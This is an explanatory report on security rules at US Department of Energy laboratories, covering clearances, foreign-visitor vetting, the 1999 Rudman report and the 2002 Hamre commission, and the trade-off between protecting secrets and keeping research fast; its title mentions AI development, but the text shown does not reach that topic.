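# Security rules and scientific productivity at US Department of Energy laboratories, and what the trade-off means for AI development

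## How security works at the DOE laboratories

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories. Their staff design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons, run accelerators and X-ray sources for visiting scientists, and work on reactors, batteries and nuclear waste clean-up. Some of this work is among the government's most secret, and much of the rest is published in open journals. DOE therefore has rules on who may enter a laboratory, what each person may see, and how thoroughly the government must check their background first. Since the late 1990s, expert panels have disagreed about whether strict security rules protect the nation or drive away the scientists it depends on.

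### Who owns the laboratories and who runs them

Three of the 17 are weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of DOE that runs the nuclear weapons programme, and classified work is concentrated there. Ten more, including Argonne, Brookhaven and Fermilab, come under DOE's Office of Science. They form the core of the open-science laboratories, whose researchers mostly do unclassified work and publish it. The remaining four focus on applied energy research and environmental clean-up.

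Individual laboratories are also divided between secret and open work. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is an open-science laboratory, but some of its employees need clearances for their jobs, and *Security Clearances* (2025) is its policy for them. The weapons laboratories have unclassified research groups that recruit from universities and work with them.

DOE employs few of the scientists at its laboratories. At 16 of the 17, a contractor (a university, a company or a consortium) manages the site and hires the staff. The federal government runs the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, itself. *Executive Report* (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015) describes the intended arrangement with contractors, in which the government decides "what" research the nation needs and the contractor decides "how" to do it. In security, DOE has traditionally prescribed much of the "how"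 as well.

DOE sets security rules for its laboratories through numbered orders. Most orders have an attachment listing requirements for contractors, which a federal contracting officer adds to each laboratory's contract. The contractor must then pass the relevant duties on to its subcontractors. If DOE cancels an order, the contractor's duties stay the same until someone amends the contract. Amendments can happen quickly. For example, Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, which lists the DOE orders that bind the laboratory's contractor, shows that the current order on foreign visitors and staff took effect on 2 April 2026, two days after DOE approved it.

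The Department of Energy's umbrella order for security, *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), or O 470.7, dates from 5 August 2026. It replaced eight older orders on matters ranging from guard forces to the accounting of nuclear material. DOE says it aims to replace "prescriptive, one-size-fits-all methods" with security based on risk. A blanket rule applies to every laboratory or employee, however sensitive the work is. The alternative, graded protection, applies strict security to a few activities and light security to the rest. Under O 470.7, each site has its own security plan, which a federal official must approve. The contractor can analyse a risk and propose how to handle it, but only the government may accept the risk. Once approved, the plan has the force of a DOE order, and DOE can fine a contractor whose breach of it endangers classified information.

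### What the rules protect

Classified information is the most tightly held category. Department of Energy regulations define it by its legal source, which is either the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 or an executive order. The Act covers knowledge of nuclear weapons and their materials, and its main category is Restricted Data. The executive order covers other national security secrets. Both kinds are classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.

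The next category down is controlled unclassified information. UCOR, a DOE clean-up contractor, describes it as unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires its holders to safeguard or to share only within limits. Examples include weaknesses in a computer system and some details of nuclear facilities. UCOR had planned to adopt the markings in order O 471.7 on 1 September 2026. DOE cancelled that order on 5 August, but the federal regulation behind it still applies.

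Export-controlled technology differs from the other categories because the restriction concerns who receives the knowledge. Federal regulations require a licence before certain equipment, software or technical know-how goes to certain foreign recipients. A conversation in an Illinois laboratory can count as an export if the listener is foreign, even though nothing crosses a border.

DOE also has its own Science and Technology Risk Matrix, which lists emerging fields that classification and export control don't cover but that DOE thinks need protection for economic or competitive reasons.

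Under the need-to-know principle, people with a clearance may see particular information only if they need it for their job, so a cleared weapons designer has no right to browse a colleague's project. Counterintelligence means detecting and thwarting foreign spying. Order O 475.3 (Department of Energy, 2026), on the department's intelligence enterprise, puts this work under a headquarters office with senior officers at the laboratories. The contractor employs these officers, but they also answer to the headquarters director. The office maintains the list of sensitive countries, runs the programme against insider threats, and advises on the risks of admitting particular foreign researchers.

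### A new hire at a weapons laboratory

Suppose Los Alamos wants to hire a US citizen who has just finished her doctorate for a job that involves weapon designs. She needs a clearance, which is the government's decision, based on a background investigation, to let a person see classified information. The Department of Energy's order *Personnel Security* (2022), O 472.2A, which DOE last amended on 28 October 2024, governs clearances. DOE has two clearance grades of its own for nuclear secrets. The higher grade, Q, which she would need, gives access to Restricted Data at every level and to the category of nuclear material that needs the most protection. The lower grade, L, gives access to Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, and to other national security information up to Secret.

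A laboratory cannot request a clearance early, because DOE forbids requests made just to build up a pool of cleared staff or to anticipate classified work that nobody has yet specified. The laboratory has to identify a real job first, so much of the wait comes after it has found the person it wants.

The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Regulation* (2009) requires a background review and a drug test for recruits who don't already hold a clearance. In outline, recruits first fill in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about their past, finances and foreign contacts. A DOE personnel security office checks the form for gaps, and a federal employee releases it to an outside investigative agency. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates most recruits, and the FBI investigates candidates for the most restricted programmes. The investigators send a report of the facts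 to DOE, where a trained federal employee weighs it against national guidelines. The contractor has no say in the decision at this stage.

If the report raises no concerns under the guidelines, DOE must decide in her favour. If it does raise one, the security office can send her written questions, interview her, obtain a credit report or ask for a psychological evaluation. If the concern is a foreign connection, the office can also consult counterintelligence officers. If doubts remain, the case goes to a formal review under procedures set by federal regulations.

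While a recruit waits for her clearance, she can do only unclassified work, if her group has any to give her. DOE can grant temporary access only for urgent needs or in exceptional circumstances. The process is much easier for a recruit who already holds a suitable clearance from another agency. DOE is supposed to decide within five working days whether to accept that clearance, not counting the time it takes to obtain old investigative records.

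Once her clearance is granted, she signs a nondisclosure agreement, and a need-to-know decision determines which files she may open. DOE security offices run automated checks of government and commercial databases for as long as she is cleared. They also collect a new questionnaire every five years until DOE completes its move to continuous vetting. She must report certain personal events, and relevant matters about cleared colleagues, as they occur. If she first reports something orally, she must confirm it in writing within three working days. If she fails to report, she can lose her clearance and therefore her job.

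Non-citizens cannot get a security clearance. In rare cases, DOE grants a limited access authorization to a non-citizen with unusual skills that a project urgently needs, if no qualified citizen is available. That person may see only information that the US government would be willing to release to his or her own country.

### A foreign researcher at an open-science laboratory

A researcher from abroad who took a postdoctoral post in battery materials at Argonne would see nothing classified and need no clearance, but would still need approval under the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026). DOE approved this order, O 142.3C, on 31 March 2026 to replace a version from January 2021. The rules had already changed between the two versions. In December 2025, Jefferson Lab (2025), an accelerator laboratory in Virginia, was telling its users about important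 changes to the vetting process.

The order applies to every foreign national, meaning anyone who is not a US citizen or national. This includes green-card holders but not dual citizens of the US and another country. The next steps depend on the researcher's country and subject.

Country is a broader notion than the passport suggests. DOE looks at where a person was born, where he holds citizenship and whom he works for, and it applies the strictest category that fits. Someone born in a listed country who is now a Canadian citizen still falls under that country's rules. There are three main groups of listed countries: state sponsors of terrorism, Countries of Risk, and a longer list of other sensitive countries. (At the weapons laboratories a 2024 statute goes further and bars citizens of four countries unless a senior official grants a waiver.)

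The laboratory enters a request in a database called the Foreign Access Central Tracking System. The request states what the researcher will work on, which areas he will enter, which DOE programme benefits, and when he will start and finish. He supplies a CV that lists every job since age 18 and has no gaps in the past ten years. He also signs a statement and faces criminal penalties if it is false.

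A researcher with ties to a Country of Risk or a state sponsor of terrorism answers a longer questionnaire instead. It asks for the contact details of recent doctoral advisers, a list of all published papers and their co-authors, and the journals the researcher has reviewed for. It also asks about government funding, military or intelligence service, and any immediate relatives who work for such a government.

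The laboratory then checks the postdoc's immigration status and whether his work involves export-controlled technology or a restricted field in the Risk Matrix. For many applicants, DOE also asks other US agencies whether they hold any information about the person, which it calls an indices check. A researcher from an unlisted country who works on a non-sensitive subject in an ordinary part of the site does not need this check. If a researcher from a listed country takes up a post, the check must be complete before he starts, and DOE advises filing the request at least 45 days ahead. In exceptional circumstances a counterintelligence consultation can replace the check, but not for employees such as our postdoc.

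The head of the local DOE office makes the final decision or delegates it to the laboratory director. Whoever signs must be a US citizen. If the researcher comes from a Country of Risk and the subject is restricted in the Risk Matrix, the local DOE office must first agree to pursue the request, someone must write a justification of how it benefits the United States, and an under secretary or a designee in Washington decides. Under the Department of Energy intelligence order, a case goes to headquarters when a laboratory's counterintelligence officer and the local office cannot agree on the risk.

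Approval lasts at most four years, or two for researchers from listed countries and for sensitive subjects, and it cannot extend past the researcher's lawful immigration status. During that time, a host is responsible for the researcher's conduct and for reporting suspicious activity, and must understand the work well enough to follow it. The laboratory must close the record within 15 days after the researcher leaves.

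Short-term users of the big research facilities face fewer checks before they start. A scientist who comes to an open-science laboratory under a user agreement, for example to run an experiment on an X-ray source, is exempt from the Risk Matrix review. If the scientist is from a sensitive country outside the two strictest groups, the indices check can finish after they have begun.

### Five ways a rule can cost research

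Each of these steps has a purpose but also hinders someone's research. The steps hinder research in five ways, which require different evidence to assess and different remedies.

1. Waiting time. A project stands still, or goes ahead without the right person, while an investigation or an indices check runs its course. The delay matters more to a two-year postdoc than to a career employee, because it uses up a larger share of the appointment.

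2. Hours of compliance. Hosts fill in database entries, staff mark documents and report foreign travel, and managers write security plans. These hours are easy to confuse with the wider oversight burden, meaning the time and money that federal approvals, audits, inspections and data requests take from research on any subject. When Glauthier and colleagues complain of duplicate assessments and uncoordinated data requests, they have that whole burden in view, and security is only one part of it.

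3. A smaller pool of recruits. The citizenship requirement removes some candidates from cleared jobs outright. Others qualify but take an offer elsewhere, because they dislike the questions or cannot afford the wait. The loss can begin well before anyone applies: the Department of Energy's *Commission on Science and Security Charter*, from the early 2000s, treats university collaborations as a "pipeline" of scientists into the weapons laboratories, so a rule that thins out the collaborations may later thin out the applicants.

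4. Lost collaboration. A foreign colleague may decide that a visit is not worth the paperwork, or a host may never send the invitation. Need-to-know has a similar effect among cleared staff, since two people with halves of the same answer may have no way of finding out. Losses of this kind leave hardly any records. The tracking system has a category for requests that DOE denied, but none for requests that nobody made.

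5. Lower morale. People who feel that their employer suspects them may work with less energy, avoid sensitive projects or leave. How a laboratory enforces a rule can matter here as much as what the rule requires, and so can the reason it gives. Morale is also the hardest of the five to measure, because surveys and resignations pick up pay, budgets and bad managers along with security.

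## The 1999 Rudman report and the case for stricter rules

In June 1999, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* argued bluntly for putting security first at the weapons laboratories. A four-member panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), a group of outside advisers on intelligence, wrote the report, which is usually called the Rudman report after the panel's chairman, Warren Rudman. The panel concluded that DOE could not fix its own security and that Congress should put the weapons programme under a new agency. Congress did so within months.

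### The spy scandal behind the report

In 1995, a US intelligence agency obtained a copy of a classified Chinese document that described seven American nuclear warheads, including the W-88, which arms the Trident II missile. DOE and then the FBI investigated how China had obtained the information. Meanwhile, a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox investigated China's acquisition of American technology more broadly. It finished a classified report in January 1999 and released a public version in May. At a joint hearing of four committees, Senator Frank Murkowski summarized the report's central claim that China had stolen design information on virtually all of the most advanced US nuclear weapons (hearing transcript, U.S. Senate, *The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board Report on DOE*, 2000).

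In March 1999, Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist whom the FBI suspected of passing secrets to China. Investigators later searched his computer and found thousands of files of weapons codes on an unclassified network. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defence information.

President Clinton asked the advisory board for an inquiry on 18 March 1999. Rudman, a former Republican senator, chose three colleagues. Ann Caracristi had been deputy director of the National Security Agency, Stephen Friedman had chaired Goldman Sachs, and Sidney Drell was a theoretical physicist at Stanford who had long advised the government on weapons and intelligence. In 90 days, they and their staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses and reviewed more than 700 documents. They visited the three weapons laboratories and two production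 sites, Oak Ridge and Pantex. When the panel wrote of the "weapons labs", it usually included the production plants. Clinton had asked about management and structure, so the panel didn't try to establish who had spied or what China had gained.

### What the panel found

Computer security was among the worst problems. In 1986, DOE inspectors warned that a user at one weapons laboratory could move a classified file to the open part of the system without being detected. In April 1999, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson confirmed that someone had transferred classified weapons codes to an unclassified system at Los Alamos. He shut down the classified computers at all three weapons laboratories for weeks. The panel wrote that even after that, a dishonest employee could copy weapons secrets to a tape and walk out with it.

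Foreign visits had grown much faster than the checks on them. Between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, the number of foreign visitors per year to the main weapons laboratories rose from 3,800 to 5,900, and the number from sensitive countries rose from 500 to more than 1,600. The panel didn't say whether these figures include permanent residents. In 1994, DOE headquarters let Los Alamos and Sandia skip some background checks to save money and clear a backlog. The FBI and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later found that suspected foreign intelligence agents had entered laboratories without officials knowing their backgrounds in advance.

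Clearances were slow to process but too easy to get. GAO had counted a backlog of more than 120,000 background investigations in the late 1980s. Yet some people held clearances only to shorten their walk from the car park, and DOE's inspector general found that one laboratory had given the top-level Q clearance to more than 2,000 employees who had no need for classified information.

DOE spent very little on counterintelligence. It budgeted $3.7 million for fiscal year 1997 and spent $2.3 million. The FBI had lent the department two agents, but recalled them in 1994 after they complained of limited access. By contrast, the fences, sensors and guards impressed the panel, and an audit had found that Los Alamos owned more than four weapons for every armed officer. The panel argued that a spy had no need to enter by force because he could apply for a visitor's pass.

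Much of this evidence came from GAO, the FBI and DOE's own inspectors, so it doesn't depend on the panel's opinion of the department. But some of it was out of date by 1999. DOE cleared its backlog of repeat investigations in 1993, according to the panel's own chronology, and the worst figures on new clearances were a decade old.

### Why the panel gave up on DOE

The panel concluded from these failures that reform from within would fail and that a new agency was needed. It argued that the laboratories hold secrets of exceptional value, that their scientific culture resists control, and that DOE had ignored repeated warnings.

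Few people disputed the value of the secrets. The United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons and designers now relied on computer simulations, so the laboratories' codes were an especially attractive target. The intelligence agencies' damage assessment of April 1999, which the panel endorsed, found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had probably accelerated its programme. It found no apparent effect so far on China's deployed missiles, and it could not separate what espionage had contributed from what China had learned from publications, conferences and its own research.

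It was much harder to show that lax laboratories had caused the loss. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board panel admitted that the record allowed "plausible inferences—but not irrefutable proof" about how secrets had reached other countries. Many government and military offices had had access to key facts about the W-88 since at least 1983, so the leak could have come from somewhere that laboratory rules would not have covered. The panel criticised investigators for nevertheless looking only at bomb designers in the national laboratories. It argued that leaders often have to act on the probability of danger. That is a reasonable basis for stricter security, but it doesn't establish how much loss the stricter rules would prevent.

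The claim about culture has the weakest support. The panel described researchers who had become arrogant from mastering a very difficult subject and who resented rules from administrators who understood little of their work. It relied mainly on interviews with officials, many of whom blamed the laboratories' culture without agreeing on how to define it. The panel reported no survey of scientists and no systematic comparison with other places where researchers handle secrets.

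The Rudman report describes some striking incidents. Someone found an unsecured safe containing Restricted Data in an area that foreign visitors used, and guards hadn't checked it since August 1998. A mid-level official reportedly implied that this was no real lapse because the lock had to be jiggled before the door would open. Another laboratory was told to monitor its outgoing email and read the messages but did not check the attachments.

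But the panel's own findings suggest that unclear reporting lines could explain such lapses. Before 1999, Sandia had answered to nine separate DOE security organisations. When the panel asked senior DOE officials whom they reported to, they always answered "It depends." People working under such confusion can neglect security without having contempt for it. Scientists also weren't the only ones at fault. Headquarters had waived the background checks in 1994, and White House budget officials had resisted paying for counterintelligence. The cause of the lapses affects the choice of remedy, because a reorganisation can clarify reporting lines but can't do much about contempt for rules.

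The history of ignored warnings is the best-documented part of the argument. Rudman told the U.S. Senate that the panel's staff had counted 29 GAO reports, 61 internal DOE reports and more than a dozen reports from special panels, all of which had found security problems over the previous 20 years. DOE was slow to act even on a presidential order. In February 1998, Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61, which told DOE to rebuild its counterintelligence. Officials fought over polygraph tests and whether the programme should cover all the laboratories, and the plan reached the laboratories only in March 1999. A change of secretary accounts for only part of the delay.

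The panel therefore predicted that reform would not last. DOE had had nine secretaries in 22 years, and Bill Richardson, the secretary at the time, had perhaps 18 months left. A task force under an earlier secretary, James Watkins, recommended security reforms in 1990, but they faded after a new administration arrived. Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis drew up another list in 1996, and DOE dropped it when he left. One official told the panel that career staff felt no need to take a secretary seriously because they would still be there after he had gone.

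The panel's prediction was sensible, but nobody could test it in 1999 because it concerned what would happen after the scandal left the news. DOE was by then reporting that it had carried out the directive's main requirements, so an outside order could change the department, though slowly.

### A new agency, and some new rules

The panel gave Congress two options. The first was a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE, the Agency for Nuclear Stewardship, whose director would also be an under secretary of energy and would report only to the secretary. The second was a wholly independent agency modeled on NASA. The panel wrote that either could work, but it agreed that the laboratories should never go to the Defense Department.

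Under both options, Congress would give the agency its own budget line, lawyers, inspector general, and security and counterintelligence chiefs. Its director would serve at least five years, to outlast the usual turnover. The agency would also cut its ties with DOE's field offices, which employed about 6,000 people. About 1,300 of them worked for the Albuquerque office, which supervised Sandia and Los Alamos, among others.

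The panel's model for day-to-day security was the National Reconnaissance Office, the Defense Department agency that manages US spy satellites. About 250 contract officers managed its more than 1,000 contracts. Security staff sat on every management team and helped plan each satellite from the start, and managers were accountable for any breach.

Some of the panel's recommendations were stricter rules in the ordinary sense. It wanted weapons laboratories to:

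- track their most sensitive documents again and monitor all computers constantly
- withdraw clearances from people who didn't need them, and suspend others at a fairly low threshold of suspicion
- require written notice of foreign travel, including holidays, from staff in sensitive jobs
- send scientists in pairs on official trips to sensitive countries
- make employees justify any visitor they wanted to invite from a sensitive country

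Most of these would have applied to particular jobs, files or visitors, so they are closer to graded protection than to a blanket rule. The panel also wanted contracts to set security standards and let each laboratory decide how to meet them, with a loss of fees if it failed. That would have given contractors more freedom to choose their methods than DOE usually allowed. More sweepingly, the panel advised laboratories to treat all foreign visitors courteously but assume that they might well be collecting information for their governments.

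### What the panel wanted to protect

The panel thought science at the laboratories was worth protecting. It traced the weapons programme back to refugees and immigrants such as Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, and doubted that the United States would have finished the atomic bomb without them. By 1995, non-citizens were earning 40 per cent of American doctorates in science and engineering, two-thirds of them on temporary visas. The panel called some foreign researchers at the weapons laboratories nearly irreplaceable and wanted the visitor programme to continue. It also wanted to keep private contractors running the laboratories, because they could offer conditions that attracted first-rate scientists.

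Drell made this case to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 23 June 1999. *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs* (1999), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, includes excerpts from his testimony. He said any reorganisation must preserve the laboratories' scientific quality, because the nation relied on it to keep the nuclear arsenal safe and reliable. He rejected calls to put the weapons programme behind higher walls, arguing that countries which protect free inquiry have done better than those which isolate their scientists. He saw no serious obstacle to collaboration between the weapons laboratories and the others under a semi-autonomous agency. He also said he knew of no scientist at the laboratories who lacked a strong sense of patriotism. This is hard to reconcile with the report's harsher passages on culture, although patriotic scientists can still be careless about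 security.

Drell and the panel both held that laboratories don't have to choose between good science and good security. The panel cited what it called a controlled experiment of a sort. It said that over the same 20 years, NASA and DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, had advanced science and technology with a respectable security record, while DOE had done so with an abominable one. The comparison is weak because the panel gave no figures for security breaches at NASA or DARPA, and neither agency designs nuclear warheads. At most, the two examples show that an organisation can do both jobs tolerably well. The panel also never estimated how many hours, recruits or collaborations the laboratories would lose under its proposals.

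### Richardson's objections and the creation of the NNSA

In the spring of 1999, Richardson assured Americans that their nuclear secrets were "safe and secure". The panel thought he had overstated the case. By the U.S. Senate hearing on 22 June, he agreed that DOE needed dramatic change and said his own plan already covered 38 of the panel's 43 recommendations. The counterintelligence budget had grown fifteenfold since 1996. He had put Ed Curran in charge of counterintelligence and had just hired Eugene Habiger, a retired general who had commanded the country's nuclear forces, to run security. He was willing to let Congress write some of the changes into law, but he opposed creating a separate agency.

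He had three main reasons. The weapons programme was only about 30 per cent of DOE, and the plutonium at Rocky Flats, a clean-up site, needed the same protection as the plutonium at Los Alamos. Security and counterintelligence chiefs who worked for the head of the weapons programme would be checking on their own boss, so he wanted them to report to the secretary. A "Berlin Wall" between weapons work and open science would also weaken the research the weapons depended on and make it harder to recruit good scientists.

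Rudman replied that a future secretary could undo anything Richardson did on his own authority. He conceded that one inspector general for the whole department was probably enough, but would not give up semi-autonomy. He said he preferred an agency inside DOE to an independent one because staying in the department would keep the link to science.

Two Democrats questioned the panel's plan to make the weapons programme semi-autonomous. Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico, home to Los Alamos and Sandia, couldn't see what semi-autonomy had to do with preventing spying. DOE's weapons managers had ignored many of the warnings and had improved only under outside pressure. Representative John Dingell, who had investigated DOE security for more than a decade, said the plan risked putting "the inmates in charge of the asylum". Their objection points to a gap in the panel's argument, because if the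 weapons programme had an anti-security culture of its own, more independence from DOE would protect that culture too. As safeguards, the panel proposed an outside oversight board and a director accountable to Congress and the president.

Congress chose the semi-autonomous model. Senators Murkowski, Jon Kyl and Pete Domenici had already rewritten their own proposal using the panel's language, and Congress included a version of the plan in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000. Clinton signed it in October 1999, and the NNSA opened on 1 March 2000. Its head is also an under secretary of energy, as the panel had proposed. The law also placed security and counterintelligence chiefs inside the new agency, against Richardson's advice.

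The NNSA took over the existing weapons programme, including its laboratories and many of its managers, just as DOE was imposing many new security measures on them. The new agency was about two months old when Los Alamos discovered that two hard drives of weapons data were missing. The panel had written that moving offices around "almost certainly will not be sufficient" unless the people in the laboratories came to see security as part of their daily work.

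## The 2002 Hamre commission and the case against blanket rules

In May 2002, the Commission on Science and Security told the Energy Secretary that DOE's policies were putting both its science and its security at risk. The chairman was John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defence who ran the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The commission agreed that weapons secrets needed strong protection. It objected to the rules that DOE and Congress had imposed in response to the Wen Ho Lee case, often with little regard for how sensitive the work was.

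### The measures of 1999 and 2000

Before 1999, DOE used polygraph tests only to investigate particular incidents. In March 1999 it began to screen about 800 people in high-risk programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2003). The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000* made screening compulsory for the department's high-risk defence programmes, which brought in 13,000 people. Richardson said that testing 800 would be enough, but Congress widened the programme again in October 2000, to about 20,000 people (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Senator Domenici warned that morale at the laboratories was already bad, according to the American Institute of Physics's *New Law Raises Concern About Morale at Weapons Laboratories* (2000).

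Richardson also tightened the rules on foreign visitors in July 1999. A list attached to the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments* (1999) exempted seven laboratories that did no classified work, including Fermilab, Lawrence Berkeley and Jefferson Lab. The exemption didn't cover visits whose host held a clearance.

Congress went further at the three weapons laboratories. From November 1999 it banned visits by citizens or agents of any country on DOE's sensitive list. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries* did not exempt permanent residents who were citizens of those countries. People who already worked at a laboratory could stay if they had passed a background review, and the secretary could grant waivers case by case. The ban ended on 12 October 2000, after the heads of the CIA, the FBI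 and DOE counterintelligence certified the visitor programmes. The Arms Control Association's *Foreign Visits to U.S. Nuclear Labs to Resume* (2000) described disruption to joint work between American and foreign laboratories.

In the same defence act, Congress let DOE fine contractors up to $100,000 for each violation of its rules on "classified or sensitive information". The term "sensitive information" had no legal definition. DOE's general counsel told contractors in January 2000 that the department would impose no penalties until it had one, according to Government Executive's *Congress creates conundrum* (2000). Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, predicted that contractors would meanwhile withhold too much to be safe.

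Hamre later wrote that DOE had "blanketed" its new measures across the department, including laboratories with no classified work, but this is only partly right. The polygraph law covered defence programmes, the ban on visitors covered three laboratories, and DOE had exempted seven others from its own visitor rules. Argonne, Brookhaven and Oak Ridge had no exemption because they did some classified research. *Security imperils research at govt. labs* (Bourge, 2002) reported that foreign scientists at Fermilab had to stop even unclassified research just after the Lee case, but that was probably before the July exemption. Other measures affected the open-science laboratories more. Their cleared staff had new reporting duties, and DOE issued new guidance on "deemed exports", such as technical conversations with foreigners.

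### High fences around narrow areas

The National Academies, which advise the government on science, worried about a crackdown before most of these measures took effect. In May 1999, *Statement on Scientific Openness and National Security* (Alberts, Wulf and Shine 1999) warned that new limits on foreign visitors would slow research and lead other countries to close their laboratories to Americans. It repeated the academies' 1995 advice to DOE to "construct high fences around narrow areas," that is, to guard a small, well-defined set of secrets very strictly and loosen controls on the rest.

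A National Academies committee developed the argument later that year in *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999). The three weapons laboratories received 6,398 foreign visitors and longer-term researchers in 1998, about 1,824 of them from sensitive countries. The committee didn't regard permanent residents as foreign nationals. Perhaps 70 to 75 per cent of the work at these laboratories was unclassified. DOE's laboratories together did only 1 or 2 per cent of the world's research and development, so weapons scientists had to keep up with others' discoveries in computing, materials and lasers. The laboratories also recruited people by letting them do open research alongside secret work, and the committee thought most first-rate researchers would turn down a career spent entirely "behind the fence".

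The committee took high-technology companies as its model. A microelectronics firm may let its scientists publish on the properties of materials while keeping its chip designs secret. The committee wanted the weapons laboratories to work the same way, under what it called a "graded regime". It also wanted DOE to speed up its checks on visitors. DOE hoped to complete an indices check in 10 days, but the checks had recently taken far longer.

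The committee as a whole had no access to the classified assessments of what China had obtained. It judged that the existing controls on foreign contacts had been generally adequate because it saw no sign of significant recent losses through those contacts, but it would also have seen none if spying had gone undetected. Graded protection depends on the committee's claim that the information worth guarding didn't overlap with the areas where science needed to be open, and that claim has important exceptions.

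### What the commission found and recommended

The hard drives that went missing from Los Alamos in May 2000 turned up more than a month later, in an area investigators had already searched twice. Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, both former members of Congress, reviewed security at the laboratory and found that the Lee affair, a recent fire and the hard-drive episode had together "devastated morale and productivity", according to APS News' *Internal and External Reviews Address Problems at Department of Energy* (2001). Their finding did not separate the damage caused by security from the damage caused by the fire. Richardson set up Hamre's commission that October. His successor, Spencer Abraham, renewed it and asked it to reject the idea that tighter security must mean worse science.

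The commission had 19 members, including William Webster, who had led both the FBI and the CIA, and James Clapper, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Charles Curtis, whose 1996 security reforms DOE had dropped, was also a member. The case against blanket rules therefore had support from people with long careers in security and intelligence. But the commission also included the director of Oak Ridge and a vice president of Sandia, who had to work under the rules. Another member, the physicist Burton Richter, called the system "badly broken" when the commission had barely begun its work.

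The commission described five problems and proposed a group of reforms for each:

1. DOE's management was dysfunctional. Headquarters, field offices, contractors and laboratories had overlapping roles, so it was hard to hold anyone accountable, and internal battles took up a great deal of time. The commission wanted a clear chain of command from the secretary to the laboratory directors, a smaller federal staff, a multi-year budget process and a single head of counterintelligence.

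2. Scientists and security staff no longer worked well together. Each laboratory director should be both chief scientist and chief security officer, with the freedom to choose methods and strict accountability for results. A new council of scientists, security staff and counterintelligence officers would develop policy for the whole department.

3. DOE had no system for ranking its risks. It couldn't compare the things it was protecting, and it set its security budgets without counting the research that security cost. The commission wanted every site to assess its risks each year, and DOE to combine the sites' plans into one.

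4. Security staff relied on paper and manual checks. Their budgets had grown, but almost none of the money went into better systems. The commission recommended biometric entry controls, and databases that would help counterintelligence officers find patterns in visits and computer use.

5. Computer security had too low a priority. The commission wanted chief information officers to take charge of it, with advice from outside experts, and wanted DOE to install protections that it had already developed.

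The first of these complaints was about federal management in general, which had harmed more than security. The Rudman panel had found the same confusion over who reported to whom, but Hamre told APS News that the panel's remedy, the NNSA, was "a sub-optimal solution to a serious problem". He later blamed the post-scandal reforms for making the confusion much worse. For example, DOE and the NNSA now ran separate counterintelligence programmes under separate chiefs, although counterintelligence requires putting all the information together.

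The commission also asked DOE to change specific rules. It wanted the department's "zero-tolerance" policy on security violations to leave room for judgement. It wanted polygraphs used mainly for investigating incidents, as in the Defense Department, with screening only for exceptionally sensitive programmes. It called for reissuing National Security Decision Directive 189, in which President Reagan had exempted most fundamental research from security controls. It also proposed that laboratory directors have a say in how much advance screening foreign visitors needed and that, in return, counterintelligence officers get full access to information about foreign nationals at the open-science laboratories.

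### How trust broke down

In *Science and Security at Risk*, published that summer in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Hamre wrote that DOE's troubles arose mainly because scientists and security staff had stopped trusting each other. Security staff believed scientists didn't understand the threat and would protect secrets only if detailed rules forced them to. Scientists believed security staff didn't understand research and cared more about proving compliance than about keeping secrets. DOE's response to the scandals deepened the distrust, especially at the weapons laboratories, where staff felt headquarters had imposed the new rules arbitrarily.

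Hamre argued that the quarrel weakened security because each group needs what the other knows. Scientists can't follow every foreign intelligence service, so they rely on security staff to tell them what to look out for. Security staff can't tell which results matter without asking the scientists who produced them. He proposed that DOE decide once whether to trust a scientist, when the scientist applies for a clearance. It would refuse people it didn't trust and rely on the judgement of those it cleared, with occasional, selective checks that didn't interfere with their work.

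This account differs from the Rudman panel's picture of arrogant researchers who resented rules. The Commission on Science and Security met no scientist who thought protecting national secrets was unimportant, and no security official who thought scientists could do without outside colleagues. The two groups disagreed about what to protect, how much, and how, which managers can at least negotiate. But few scientists would tell a panel of former intelligence chiefs that secrecy didn't matter, so these interviews can't rule out the carelessness that the Rudman panel described.

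The evidence that the crackdown had harmed research was also thin. Scientists at two laboratories told Bourge anonymously that the new procedures had made recruitment harder, especially from overseas, and had delayed some classified projects, but that the effects on unclassified work were mostly administrative. To show how international science had become, Hamre reported that foreign students had grown from 16 to 19 per cent of staff at the unclassified laboratories between 1996 and 2000. There is no sign in these figures that foreigners had begun to leave by 2000, although it was too early to be sure.

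### Running faster and slowing rivals

Hamre came to believe that the real tension was between two goals of national security, although people usually describe it as a conflict between scientists who want openness and security officials who want secrecy. For 50 years the United States had paid for research so that its soldiers would have better equipment than their opponents. It therefore wanted its own scientists to advance as fast as possible and to stop rivals from catching up by theft. A security rule can help with the second goal and hurt the first.

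Suppose a new rule delays a rival's programme by three months but delays the equivalent American work by six. The rule has worked as intended, but the American lead is three months shorter. On this view, lost research is a loss of security, so security officials have as much reason to care about it as scientists do. Showing that a rule makes theft harder is also not enough to justify it.

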